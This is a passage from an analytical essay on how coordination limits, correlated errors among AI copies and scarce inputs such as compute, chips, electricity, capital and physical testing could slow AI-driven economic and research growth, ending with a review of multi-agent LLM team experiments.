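The first factor, L, is the firm's competence, which depends on its workers' task skills. The second is the benefit of dividing up the work, which rises quickly as a small firm grows and then levels off. With φ set to 1.75, it multiplies output per worker by at most about 5.8. The third is what workers gain from building on their colleagues' work, and the fourth is what they lose by spreading their attention over more colleagues. The product of the last two is (1+m)^(y−1), which shrinks as the firm grows if y is below 1.

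Output per worker peaks where the gain from dividing the work more finely exactly offsets the extra cost of coordination. Taking logarithms and setting the slope to zero gives φ/(1+m)² = (1−y)/(1+m), so the best size is

m = φ/(1−y) − 1.

Suppose six programmers each have a y of 0.75. They produce 3.6 units each alone and 5.0 each in a firm of six, which is the best size. If another six join, they would each produce 4.8 in a single firm of twelve, so they do better as two firms of six. The next table gives the best size for higher values of y, and how much less each worker would produce in a firm of a million.

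| Coordination ability y | Best size | Output per worker in a firm of a million, compared with the best size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 93% lower |
| 0.97 | about 57 | 23% lower |
| 0.99 | 174 | 7% lower |
| 0.999 | 1,749 | 0.5% lower |
| 1 or above | no limit | larger is always better |

The sizes themselves mean little, because Imas and colleagues chose the formula and the value of φ for illustration. Their average human, with a y of about 0.78, would work best in a firm of seven. The ratios between sizes are more informative, since halving the gap between y and 1 roughly doubles the best size whatever φ is.

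A firm's competence, L, doesn't affect its best size, because it multiplies output equally in firms of any size. The programmers in the example score 9 at coding but only 1 at writing, and since a firm needs both, their competence is 1.8. If they team up with writers who have the opposite scores, the firm's competence rises to 5 and each worker produces nearly three times as much, but the best firm still has six workers. Similarly, an AI that beat every human at both tasks and coordinated only as well as an average person would make cheaper products but still work best in firms of about seven copies.

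The assumption that task skills and coordination are separate is probably too strong. A more capable AI should misread fewer instructions and pass on fewer mistakes, which would also improve its coordination. Progress in task skills could then indirectly raise the best group size.

### Mixed firms and the size of the market

Better coordination raises output by a larger percentage in larger firms. Raising y, the measure of coordination, by 0.01 adds about 2% to the output of a firm of six and about 15% to that of a firm of a million. As a firm grows, it therefore has more reason to employ whoever coordinates best. If AIs coordinate better than people, the firm replaces people with AIs, which raises its average y and increases its best size again. Replacing people with AIs that coordinate worse would lower the average and limit the firm's size.

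Present-day AI seems to be in the second position, since Imas and colleagues cite scale exponents of only 0.48 to 0.68 for teams of AI agents. They see early support for their model in a finding that start-ups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than similar start-ups. This is weak evidence because firm size in the model includes AI copies, while the finding covers only human employees.

How large a firm gets also depends on its market. When y is below 1, a growing market fills up with more firms of roughly the best size, and each firm's share of sales shrinks towards zero. When y is above 1, splitting production between firms loses the advantage of size, so in a large enough market one firm ends up supplying almost everything. With an exponent of 1.1, for example, doubling a very large firm's output raises its costs by only 88%. A small market can't support a firm that large. In the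 example's niche market, buyers want at most 200 units even if the price falls to zero.

Once one firm supplies a whole market, further improvements in coordination eventually make the firm smaller. Suppose a million copies meet the market's demand when output scales with the number of copies to the power of 1. With an exponent of 1.1, about 285,000 copies could produce the same amount. Lower prices increase sales, but if output per copy grows faster than sales, the firm needs fewer copies. Fourie, in *AI and the Research Team*, models a similar rise and fall in the size of research teams, but for a different reason. Teams grow at first because AI makes each piece of work cheaper to carry out, then shrink as AI takes over their members' tasks. In both models, output can keep growing after the organisation has begun to shrink.

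Imas and colleagues call these results scenarios that follow from their assumptions, not forecasts. They expect that in practice, regulation, competition between AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts will stop any one firm from growing without limit.

### Best size and number of doublings

The best size is a poor guide to how long an organisation could keep growing. A firm that starts with one worker would reach the best size of 174 after between seven and eight doublings. Competition would stop it there, because rivals of that size could charge a price that a larger firm couldn't match. The number of AI copies could keep doubling, in more firms of the same size.

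But the penalty for being too large is small when y is close to 1. If y is 0.99, a firm of a million copies is thousands of times its best size but produces only 7% less per copy than a firm of the best size. An advantage of size that the formula leaves out, such as spreading the cost of training an AI over more copies, could easily make up for this. If y is 0.75, the firm of a million would produce 93% less per copy, and such an advantage is unlikely to make up for that.

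In the growth model used earlier, which ignores rivals, y serves as the scale exponent γ for large firms. If gains start at twice upkeep, growth stops after 4 doublings when y is 0.75, 33 when it is 0.97 and 100 when it is 0.99. Halving the gap between y and 1 therefore doubles the number of doublings an organisation could go through if no rival undercut it, but adds only about one doubling to the best size. Better coordination would thus extend the growth of an AI-run organisation far more if it were protected from competition, for example by a patent or a government.

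The model compares economies with different levels of AI ability but doesn't include how quickly AI moves between them. If developers halved the gap between y and 1 every year, the best size would roughly double every year and stop growing when they stopped making progress.

### Why research cannot all happen at once

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) starts from a difference between research and ordinary production. A factory owner who doubles the workers, machines and land can at least make twice as many of the same goods, but two teams that do the same research produce only one discovery. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks to be done at the same time, and then combine the results.

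Standard models allow for some wasted effort as researchers are added. If doubling the number of researchers always speeds up research by 23%, the median in Davidson and Houlden's simulations, a thousandfold increase makes research eight times as fast. But a trillionfold increase makes it 4,000 times as fast, and adding more researchers never stops helping. Trammell thinks this is implausible. Chan and colleagues, who use a model of this type, acknowledge that economists have tested such models only against growth of a few per cent a year. The equations also imply that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in a finite time.

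Trammell gives the example of engineers who want a robot factory to produce robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but until they have one, adding engineers can't eliminate the time these steps take.

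Trammell concludes that useful research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the amount that current tools and methods can divide, coordinate and combine. He calls these tools and methods parallelisation technology, and gives Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents as an example. The parallelisation limit is fixed at any moment but rises as the tools improve. He thinks, though he offers no measurement, that in the past the limit usually rose fast enough to hold progress back less than a shortage of researchers did.

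Two features of AI research keep the limit finite. First, a million AI researchers have to make plans that don't overlap, learn from each other's results and choose promising directions. Second, AI research has what Trammell calls serial depth. Many calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones. If a run takes 30 days, a thousand times as many chips might complete a thousand runs in that time, but they won't necessarily complete one run in 43 minutes. Faster chips or better methods would shorten each run. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) describes other problems that computers have to solve step by step, including simulating some physical systems.

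A company also can't avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once. A model with ten trillion weights, each either 0 or 1, has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. Trammell calculates that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a device that could store them all.

Serial depth limits the speed of research but doesn't cap how far it can go. If each round of research took at least a month and could at most double the software's efficiency, efficiency could double no more than twelve times a year, but the doublings could continue for many years. Ord considers a minimum time per round particularly likely. He expects growth to speed up while AI takes over from human researchers, then settle into exponential growth at the much faster pace of machines, and then slow down as the software approaches its limits. This would give a long stretch of truly exponential growth,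 which the standard model with r above 1 does not.

### Three cases for the feedback loop

What happens after AI takes over research depends on how fast the parallelisation limit rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

1. The limit rises at least as fast as the available research effort. It never gets in the way, and research accelerates as in the standard model.
2. The limit rises more slowly than research effort, but fast enough to outrun the growing difficulty of research. Research still accelerates, but more slowly.
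3. The limit rises only just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth then settles down to an ordinary exponential.

All three assume that r, the returns to research, is above 1.

A simplified version of the argument fits into the equation used earlier to define r. On fixed hardware, research effort rises in proportion to the software's efficiency, A. Suppose the limit rises in proportion to A^κ. When κ is below 1, effort eventually overtakes the limit. From then on, the growth rate is proportional to

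A^(κλ − β),

where λ and β have the same meaning as before. Growth speeds up only if κ is greater than β/λ, which equals 1/r.

Chan and colleagues use values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which make r about 1.39. They assume that efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months. The next table combines their figures with different values of κ, for a company already at the parallelisation limit at the start. The last column uses Forethought's estimate that software could double about 40 more times.

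| Rise in the limit when efficiency doubles | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 40 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% or more | 24% shorter | 18 months | 19 months |
| 80% | 12% shorter | 27 months | 38 months |
| 65% | the same | 45 months | 15 years |
| 41% | 24% longer | 12 years | about 8,500 years |

The first three rows correspond to Trammell's cases. In the fourth, the limit rises too slowly to allow even exponential growth. If the limit didn't rise at all, each doubling would take about twice as long as the last.

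In this model, a parallelisation limit changes how many years growth takes but not how many doublings are possible. Without a binding limit, the company uses up all 40 doublings in 19 months. In the third case, the same doublings take 15 years at a steady rate. Poor coordination among AI researchers could therefore make exponential growth last for more years by preventing the acceleration that would have ended it sooner.

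The results are also very sensitive to κ. If the limit rises by 80% with each doubling of efficiency, something like an explosion is still possible, but if it rises by 41%, ten doublings take more than a decade. Trammell notes that researchers have barely studied how fast the limit rises, so past data on r alone can't show which case applies.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) proves the same threshold for a different situation, in which a company moves a growing share of its AI researchers to other work, such as safety. With an r of about 1.39, growth becomes exponential if the company has moved 47% of them by the time capability has risen tenfold, and 85% by the time it has risen a thousandfold. The equation is the same if those researchers stay on the project but have nothing useful to do, so after a thousandfold rise an AI workforce could be wasting about 85% of its effort and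 still grow exponentially. To stop growth from accelerating, the wasted share has to keep rising as the workforce grows, because a constant share, however large, would only delay the acceleration.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

Copies of one AI also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell points out that their biases would be closely related even if every copy were as clever as Einstein. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, who debated it for decades.

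A standard formula from statistics shows how much this could matter. If n copies each make an estimate and the correlation between any two copies' errors is ρ, averaging their answers is as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent ones, and so are a million. The number can never exceed 1/ρ. The formula applies to judgements that nobody can easily check, such as which research direction is most promising. Shared errors do less harm when a computer can check each answer, as it can a mathematical proof, because one correct attempt is enough. But if all the copies overlook the same approach, running more of them still won't find it.

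The model of firms by Imas and colleagues has a similar feature, which they call mosaic intelligence. An AI that scored 3 at both coding and writing would be more competent than any of the specialists in their example, who each have a competence of 1.8 working alone. But a mixed team of those specialists reaches 5, while a team of identical copies of the AI stays at 3 however large it gets.

Developers may be able to make copies more varied. AI teams are currently much less diverse than human ones, which Trammell considers a severe limitation. But he expects further training, and AI that keeps learning as it works, to eventually allow them to become more diverse than human teams, because artificial neural networks are much easier to change than brains.

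Imas and colleagues expect copies to coordinate well partly because their weights are identical. Versions trained differently to add variety might therefore coordinate less well, and their aims might also diverge. Giving identical copies different instructions or evidence would be safer, but would probably change their habits of thought less than different training would.

Halving the correlation between copies, ρ, doubles the largest number of independent opinions a company can get from them, so it allows one more useful doubling of the number of copies. To keep raising this parallelisation limit, developers would have to keep finding new ways to make the copies differ.

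### A large gain and an infinite one

Trammell accepts that AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. He thinks replacing human researchers with AI could bring a large one-time jump in how many can usefully work together. But he argues that even a very large jump leaves a finite limit, which a fast-growing population of AI researchers may eventually reach. He still thinks automation will probably produce a technological explosion.

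Suppose the limit jumps after automation, so that a company could usefully employ J times as many AI researchers as it has. Their number then doubles each time efficiency doubles, while the limit rises more slowly. Under the simplified equation, they reach the limit after log₂J / (1−κ) doublings of efficiency.

| Rise in the limit when efficiency doubles | Doublings before it binds, if J is 10 | Doublings before it binds, if J is 1,000 |
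|---|---|---|
| 65% | 12 | 36 |
| 41% | 7 | 20 |
| none | 3 | 10 |

In the most favourable of these cases, a finite jump would be nearly as good as an infinite one, because a company would use up most of Forethought's 40 doublings before reaching the limit. But J measures only the room left after the first AI researchers have started work, and they could use up a lot of it immediately. Chan and colleagues estimate that if expert-level AIs cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer could already run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers, while leading AI companies employ thousands. The jump would have to be roughly a thousandfold just to give the first generation enough useful work.

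AI could also speed up research without using more researchers. Trammell says that AIs may improve their judgement about which experiments are worth running much faster than people do, and that they presumably won't leave to found competing companies. A company at its parallelisation limit could therefore still progress by making each researcher better. Tadepalli's distinction between efficiency and capability matters because the limit applies most directly to gains that a company uses to run more copies.

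The two models could both be right about different parts of the same company, though they seem to disagree about whether coordination limits could disappear altogether. Imas and colleagues allow y to reach 1 or more, at which point a firm can grow without becoming less productive. Trammell argues that only a finite number of researchers can usefully work together at any moment. A company could reach Imas and colleagues' threshold in its ordinary business and still face Trammell's limit in its research, because doing the same work twice can serve twice as many customers but doesn't help make discoveries. It could then keep adding AI copies as fast as it could buy chips and find customers, even while its software improved at only a steady rate.

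Trammell proposes measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as making a small language model train faster, for a fixed time. Researchers could see at what size the agents mostly repeat each other's work, and how much that size rises with better coordination tools. The fixed time matters because, over a longer period, the easy improvements would run out and progress would slow even if the agents coordinated perfectly.

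## The view that scarce inputs end the growth first

AI workers need chips, electricity, test results and customers, all of which are harder to multiply than the workers themselves. Many economists therefore expect growth to slow to the pace of whichever necessary input improves most slowly, however well AIs coordinate.

### The slowest step

If AI can't speed up the steps that take a tenth of the time in a fixed sequence, the whole sequence gets at most ten times as fast, as in Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. That is 3.3 doublings. If those steps take only 1% of the time, the limit is a hundredfold, or 6.6 doublings.

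The same arithmetic applies to AI's own software. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider two processes that are both needed to train a model. If each uses half the computing power and AI makes one of them need almost none, training takes about half as much computing power as before. Training efficiency then stalls after a single doubling, unless AI can improve the other process too.

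The limit is looser if people can move to the slow steps. In Tadepalli's model, researchers concentrate on whatever AI can't do. With 90% of research tasks automated and unlimited computing power for the AIs, research could go about 370 times as fast as with people alone, or 8.5 doublings. But this works only for steps that more people can speed up, which excludes steps like waiting for a cell culture to grow.

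It also matters whether the limit applies to size or speed. A factory whose output can rise at most tenfold stops growing when it reaches that limit, but a laboratory that can work at most ten times as fast keeps making discoveries, although they get harder to find.

### Weak links in the whole economy

A weak link is a necessary step or input that doesn't improve with the rest and so holds back the whole. How much it holds back depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 1 or more, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of another, but if σ is below 1, even an infinite amount can't.

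Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, ask what would happen if some tasks became infinitely productive and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy's costs, output is multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

| Tasks made infinitely productive | Output multiplied by, if σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
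| All cognitive work (a third of costs) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of all tasks | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

At σ = 0.5 the formula gives the same answer as the fixed sequence of steps. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, which makes the gains much smaller. The calculation probably understates the gains from automating cognitive work, because it leaves out any work displaced workers might do in other jobs. The choice of σ matters even more than this omission, since with 95% of tasks automated it can change the result from fewer than two doublings to about 13.

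A low limit on the number of doublings doesn't rule out very fast growth before output reaches that limit. If the 3.6-fold gain came over ten years, output would grow by about 14% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) make the same general point in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, which reviews nine arguments against growth of 30% a year or more. They found that many of the arguments rely on a bottleneck but don't include an estimate of how much growth it would still allow.

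### What past automation suggests

Jones and Tonetti base their forecasts on US automation since 1950. They asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in several sectors and to estimate the fraction of each task that machines did in different years. They combined its answers with official figures for output, capital and labour.

In their model, a business hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a person, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving faster than people. Across the private business sector, machines' productivity at a given task grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's.

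Jones and Tonetti then calculate that if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Improving machines on a fixed set of tasks soon adds little to output, because the other tasks limit it.

This result is less solid than the precise figure suggests. The calculation assumes, without testing, that tasks are weak links. With σ at 0.1, the loss falls to 57%, and with σ at 0.5, the value in Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 version, it rises to 134%, which looks impossible. The result also depends on ChatGPT's estimates. If they overstate the rate of automation twofold, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

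They simulate a future economy in which automation and research speed each other up. If AI continues the pattern since 1950, growth in income per person rises only from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than without the acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth is close to 10% a year by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. If 3% of tasks do, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, and the economy takes about 140 years to double.

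The long-run results are fragile. In the January version, growth on the historical pattern eventually becomes explosive. In the March version, it approaches a steady 19% a year, unless AI automates every task or some tasks always need people. Both versions predict only small gains by 2060, because growth accelerates only after the vast majority of weak links are gone (Jones, 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*).

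Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects mainly that automation will come sooner than Jones allows for. It therefore forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario it discusses. The objection seems right for work done on a computer, because AI models' time horizons have been doubling every few months and nothing in the record since 1950 suggests automation at that speed. That record may still be a fair guide to physical work.

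### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, usually by training models, and this takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. If thinking can't replace experiments, adding more AI researchers at a company with fixed hardware will soon make little difference.

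Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how much faster software could improve with unlimited AI researchers but no additional computing power. The table gives the results, assuming that research labour and computing power start out equally important.

| Elasticity of substitution σ | Greatest speed-up of software progress | In doublings |
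|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1 |
| 0.67 | 4 times | 2 |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 5 |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times | 10 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

Critics of the software feedback loop have used an estimate of about 0.7 from US manufacturing, which implies a limit of about six times. Forethought doubts that this figure applies to AI research. Such estimates come from settings where the amount of labour per machine varied about twofold, whereas an AI workforce could grow by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not of workers becoming cleverer or thinking faster.

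When AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can also run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models count, and that their number stays the same. Forethought's best argument is probably that the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of computing power over the past decade, so companies could run fewer such experiments, yet progress didn't slow down.

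The only direct estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, disagree. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studies how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing power as computing became cheaper relative to wages. In the paper's basic model, σ is 2.58, which means researchers can easily replace computing power. When the model allows for experiments growing in size with the leading AI models, σ is about zero, which means researchers can hardly replace it.

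Neither number deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and they assumed research always used a third as much computing power as training. In the second model, this means assuming the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if it did.

A related worry is that some software improvements work only in larger training runs. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, better software helps only until it has caught up with the available training compute, and progress on fixed hardware then stops. But developers may have found so many improvements of this kind because they were building ever larger models, and they might look for other kinds if they couldn't scale up. Epoch AI considers the argument suggestive and the evidence shaky.

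Forethought thinks σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and cognitive labour, is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, scarce compute would barely affect the early part of a software explosion. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute doubles about 17 times in under a year without new hardware.

Even if nothing can replace experiments, the need for them would slow growth without ending it, because computing power keeps growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If research effort could grow only that fast, and the returns to research, r, were about 1, software efficiency would also grow about 3.3-fold a year, close to the threefold rate they use for recent progress.

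### Chips, electricity and sites

If chips are the scarcest input, growth slows to the rate at which companies can add them. At present that still means a doubling every seven months, which would give ten doublings in under six years if it continued. That pace will be hard to sustain, because the factory capacity that AI can take over from other chips is limited and new factories take years to build. A chip shortage would slow growth for years at a time, but would end it only if companies stopped building factories.

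Electricity supply would allow a similar amount of growth. Forethought thinks AI's share of the world's electricity could rise a hundredfold, which is 6.6 doublings. If AI chips' power use doubled every seven months, AI would reach that share in just under four years. More efficient chips would extend that time. After reaching that share, AI could expand only as fast as the world built power stations and made AI chips more efficient.

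Finding places to build may be the tighter limit for now. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition stopped at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers had cancelled $85 billion of projects in three years.

When a town refuses a data centre, the company usually builds it somewhere else, with some delay and extra expense. Refusals would end growth only if they spread to nearly every place with enough electricity. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly think that regulation in general could prevent explosive growth, but that this would usually take lasting cooperation between countries and control over many separate developers.

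### Capital

Companies have to pay for all this before it earns anything. If investment in AI were 1% of the world's output and tripled every year, it would equal all of that output in a little over four years, so its growth would have to slow well before then. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as the risk that AI companies "run out of GDP".

The limit moves if AI makes the economy larger. Erdil and Besiroglu imagine AI that can do the work of an average American worker, with no further technological progress. They find that the economy would grow by more than 30% a year if the equipment for one such AI worker cost less than

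$150,000 × s^(10/7),

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. They estimate the cost at about $15,000, and at that price a saving rate of 20% is enough. At $150,000, people would have to save everything they produced. The result therefore depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker, and it also assumes that AI can do every kind of job.

Money could easily run short before AI reaches that stage, because investors fund much of AI companies' spending and could lose patience. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. A lack of capital could permanently end one company's growth, but it is more likely to pause the industry's, since chips and software keep getting cheaper and later investors can take advantage of the lower prices.

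### Physical tests

Some knowledge comes only from waiting to see what happens. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives the example of a cancer drug. Researchers have to identify a mutation, work out how the protein behaves, find a compound that disrupts it, and then test the compound in cells, animals and people. Suppose this takes ten years, and five of them go to tests that nobody can speed up. Even if AI did everything else instantly, it would at most double the speed of drug development.

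In his model, the benefit of slightly better machines depends on the share of the research budget spent on machines. If that share is 20%, a 1% rise in their productivity speeds up research by 0.2%. The share shrinks as machines get better at the same tasks and grows when they take over new ones. So the benefit of more intelligence keeps falling unless AI also learns to do more kinds of work, such as running the laboratory.

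Slow tests matter most when each round of work depends on the results of the last. They don't limit how many drugs a company can develop at once. But if every generation of a product needs five years of testing and is twice as good as the one before, quality doubles every five years however many AIs work on it. This growth is slow but can last a long time. A reliable simulation that replaced some of the tests would speed it up.

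### Customers

Limited demand can end a single product's growth altogether. People have only so many hours to use an app, and once everyone who wants it has it, adding programmers won't make it grow. A company can move into other markets, as Patel expects automated firms to do, but the economy as a whole can only shift its spending towards whatever remains scarce.

Human labour could remain a scarce input, because people may want some work to be done by other people. Erdil and Besiroglu think this argument underrates AI that could replace people across a wide range of jobs. But some preferences for human work don't depend on quality. Jones and Tonetti mention professional sport among the tasks that people will probably still do for decades. If consumers spent most of their money on such things, measured growth could be very slow even while the number of AI copies kept doubling.

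### Bottlenecks on the move

Software development is an early example of AI speeding up one step of a process. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. Agents that work alongside a programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

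Much less of this reached users. Developers started 50% more projects but made only 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. Coding went through about one and a half doublings, while releases went through less than half of one. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found somewhat more new apps but no increase in total use. They estimate the elasticity of substitution (σ) between AI and human effort at 0.25, which would mean that people's part of the work tightly limits total output.

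That estimate describes how people worked when the tools were new. Developers may have needed time to change how they review and test code, and later agents could take over some of that work. The flat use of apps fits better with a shortage of users' time than with a delay in production.

### Telling a delay from an end

AI may eventually automate a weak link or find a way around it. If Jones and Tonetti are right, most US productivity growth since 1950 came about this way. Forethought adds that companies can reorganise to make better use of whatever becomes abundant, and that fast-thinking AIs might do in days or weeks what takes human organisations years. In Tadepalli's model, each halving of the share of research tasks that need people raises the ceiling on research speed almost sixfold.

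An input ends growth only if its supply can't increase, nothing can replace it and each unit of output keeps requiring the same amount of it. Chips, power and capital don't meet these conditions until growth gets much closer to physical limits. Tasks that the law or customers reserve for people might meet them much sooner.

Spending can help show which case applies. When an input is a weak link, its share of the budget should rise as everything else gets cheaper. If the price of AI research labour fell tenfold and laboratories spent a growing share of their money on experiments, that would suggest experiments were holding them back. So far, OpenAI has reported movement the other way. In July 2026 it said the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This probably reflects AI taking over new tasks, and the share could still fall once it has taken them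 over.

An experiment would be more convincing, as Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, perhaps with AI agents in place of people to save money. The trial would have to run long enough for the teams to change their methods. If extra AI labour still added almost nothing, the shortage of computing power would be more than a temporary problem.

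Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how much AI now speeds up AI research. For progress to keep accelerating without more hardware or people, a one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of model capability would have to make research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic engineers' own estimate of a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% a point and is probably too high. But the effect of each point seems to be growing. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that nobody knows when frictions will begin to slow automated research, and recommends tracking them.

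The figures for software could be tracked in the same way. If releases catch up with coding as AI takes over review and testing, human checking only delayed them. If the gap between coding and releases widens with each new generation of tools, developers are running into a limit that better coding can't remove.

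## What experiments show when AI agents are added to a task

An AI agent is a model that works through a task step by step, often using tools such as a web browser. If coordination took no effort, a hundred copies of an agent should do about a hundred times as much work as one. Researchers can test this by giving the same task to one agent and to groups of different sizes. In 2025, groups often did worse than a single agent with the same computing power. Groups of late-2026 models do better, but most of the gain is in speed, and each added agent contributes less than the one before.

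### Dividing a budget and adding to it

Some experiments divide a fixed amount of computing power among the agents, so a team of four has no more in total than one agent working alone. The result shows whether splitting up the work helps or hurts. Other experiments give each agent its own allotment. This is closer to what a growing organisation does, but it mixes the benefit of extra computing power with the overhead of coordination. Tran and Kiela (2026) cite Anthropic's 2025 view that extra computing power explained much of the apparent advantage of teams, in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*.

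### Teams of 2025 models

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied records of agents' actions to find the causes of failure. In the first version of the study, described in *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), experts examined five open-source systems on 150 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure. Clearer roles and better management of the agents did not solve the problem. The collection later grew to more than 1,600 records from seven systems, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026).

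*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that about 42% of the failures came from faults in the specification, such as ambiguous instructions, 37% from agents working at cross purposes, and 21% from poor checking of results. Imas and colleagues cite failure rates of 41–87% from this research as evidence of severe coordination friction. That reading seems too strong, because a single agent can also misread an ambiguous instruction, and the failure rates don't show how often one agent would have failed at the same tasks.

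Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams of up to four, giving each team the same total computing budget as the single agent. They tested nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agents in some teams worked separately, while those in other teams reported to a coordinator, talked to each other, or did both.

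| Task | Success rate of one agent | Success rate of the best kind of team | Change across the four kinds of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | −11% to +6% |
| Using a command line | 34% | 35% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-like game | 57% | 35% | −70% to −39% |

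The financial questions divide up easily. One agent could study the news, another a company's official filings and a third its operations, while a coordinator combined the findings. A single agent had to do these tasks in sequence and covered less. In the planning game, each step depends on the last. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the stock of materials, which every agent could already see. Messages about these needless subtasks used up the budget.

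Kim and colleagues also concluded that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of the tasks. If that were a general rule, teams would help less and less as models improved. But on the study's own office tasks, the best teams improved on a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time. The threshold may also partly reflect the tests, which leave a strong agent little room to improve, whereas a company could give its strong agents harder work.

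Imas and colleagues report that uncoordinated agents in this study amplified errors up to 17 times, a figure that estimates the extra computation caused by failed coordination. The share of tasks that ended in failure rose much less, to between 1.1 and 1.3 times the single agent's.

Tran and Kiela, at Stanford, compared a single agent with five kinds of small team on questions that require several linked facts, using Qwen3, a version of DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models. The single agent and each team had the same total number of thinking tokens, the chunks of text a model produces while working towards an answer. With 500 tokens, single agents answered 39% of the questions correctly on average, pairs of agents that debated answered 38%, and teams that divided the question into subtasks answered 34%. Teams did better with only 100 tokens, but that was too few for useful reasoning. With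 larger budgets, the single agent was always best or statistically tied with the best.

They explain this with a theorem from information theory. If an agent writes a message using only what it knows, the message can't contain more information about the answer than the agent had. An ideal reasoner that sees everything therefore does at least as well as one that relies on other agents' summaries. Real models make poor use of very long texts, so Tran and Kiela expect teams to do as well as single agents when there is a lot to read. The theorem also doesn't apply when agents collect different information, as in the financial analysis. It is therefore a better argument against splitting a single question than against splitting a large project.

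### Copies that agree too readily

Agents that answer the same question can correct each other only if they make different mistakes. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured the variety within groups of 1 to 30 copies of a model. Most of the tests used a small model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. Each copy answered alone and then revised its answer twice after reading the others' answers.

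Thirty debating copies produced as much variety as 1.2 independent agents on hard multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on mathematical word problems. On the word problems, copies that only rechecked their own work produced as much variety as about six independent agents. Rechecking accounted for nearly all of the improvement usually credited to debate. It raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, while reading other copies' answers changed it by no more than three.

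Groups that mixed models from three different developers did not hit this ceiling, which supports the earlier argument that copies of a model miss the same things. But the agents in these groups were voting on one answer, and agents that write different parts of a program don't need to disagree to be useful.

### Larger groups of 2026 models

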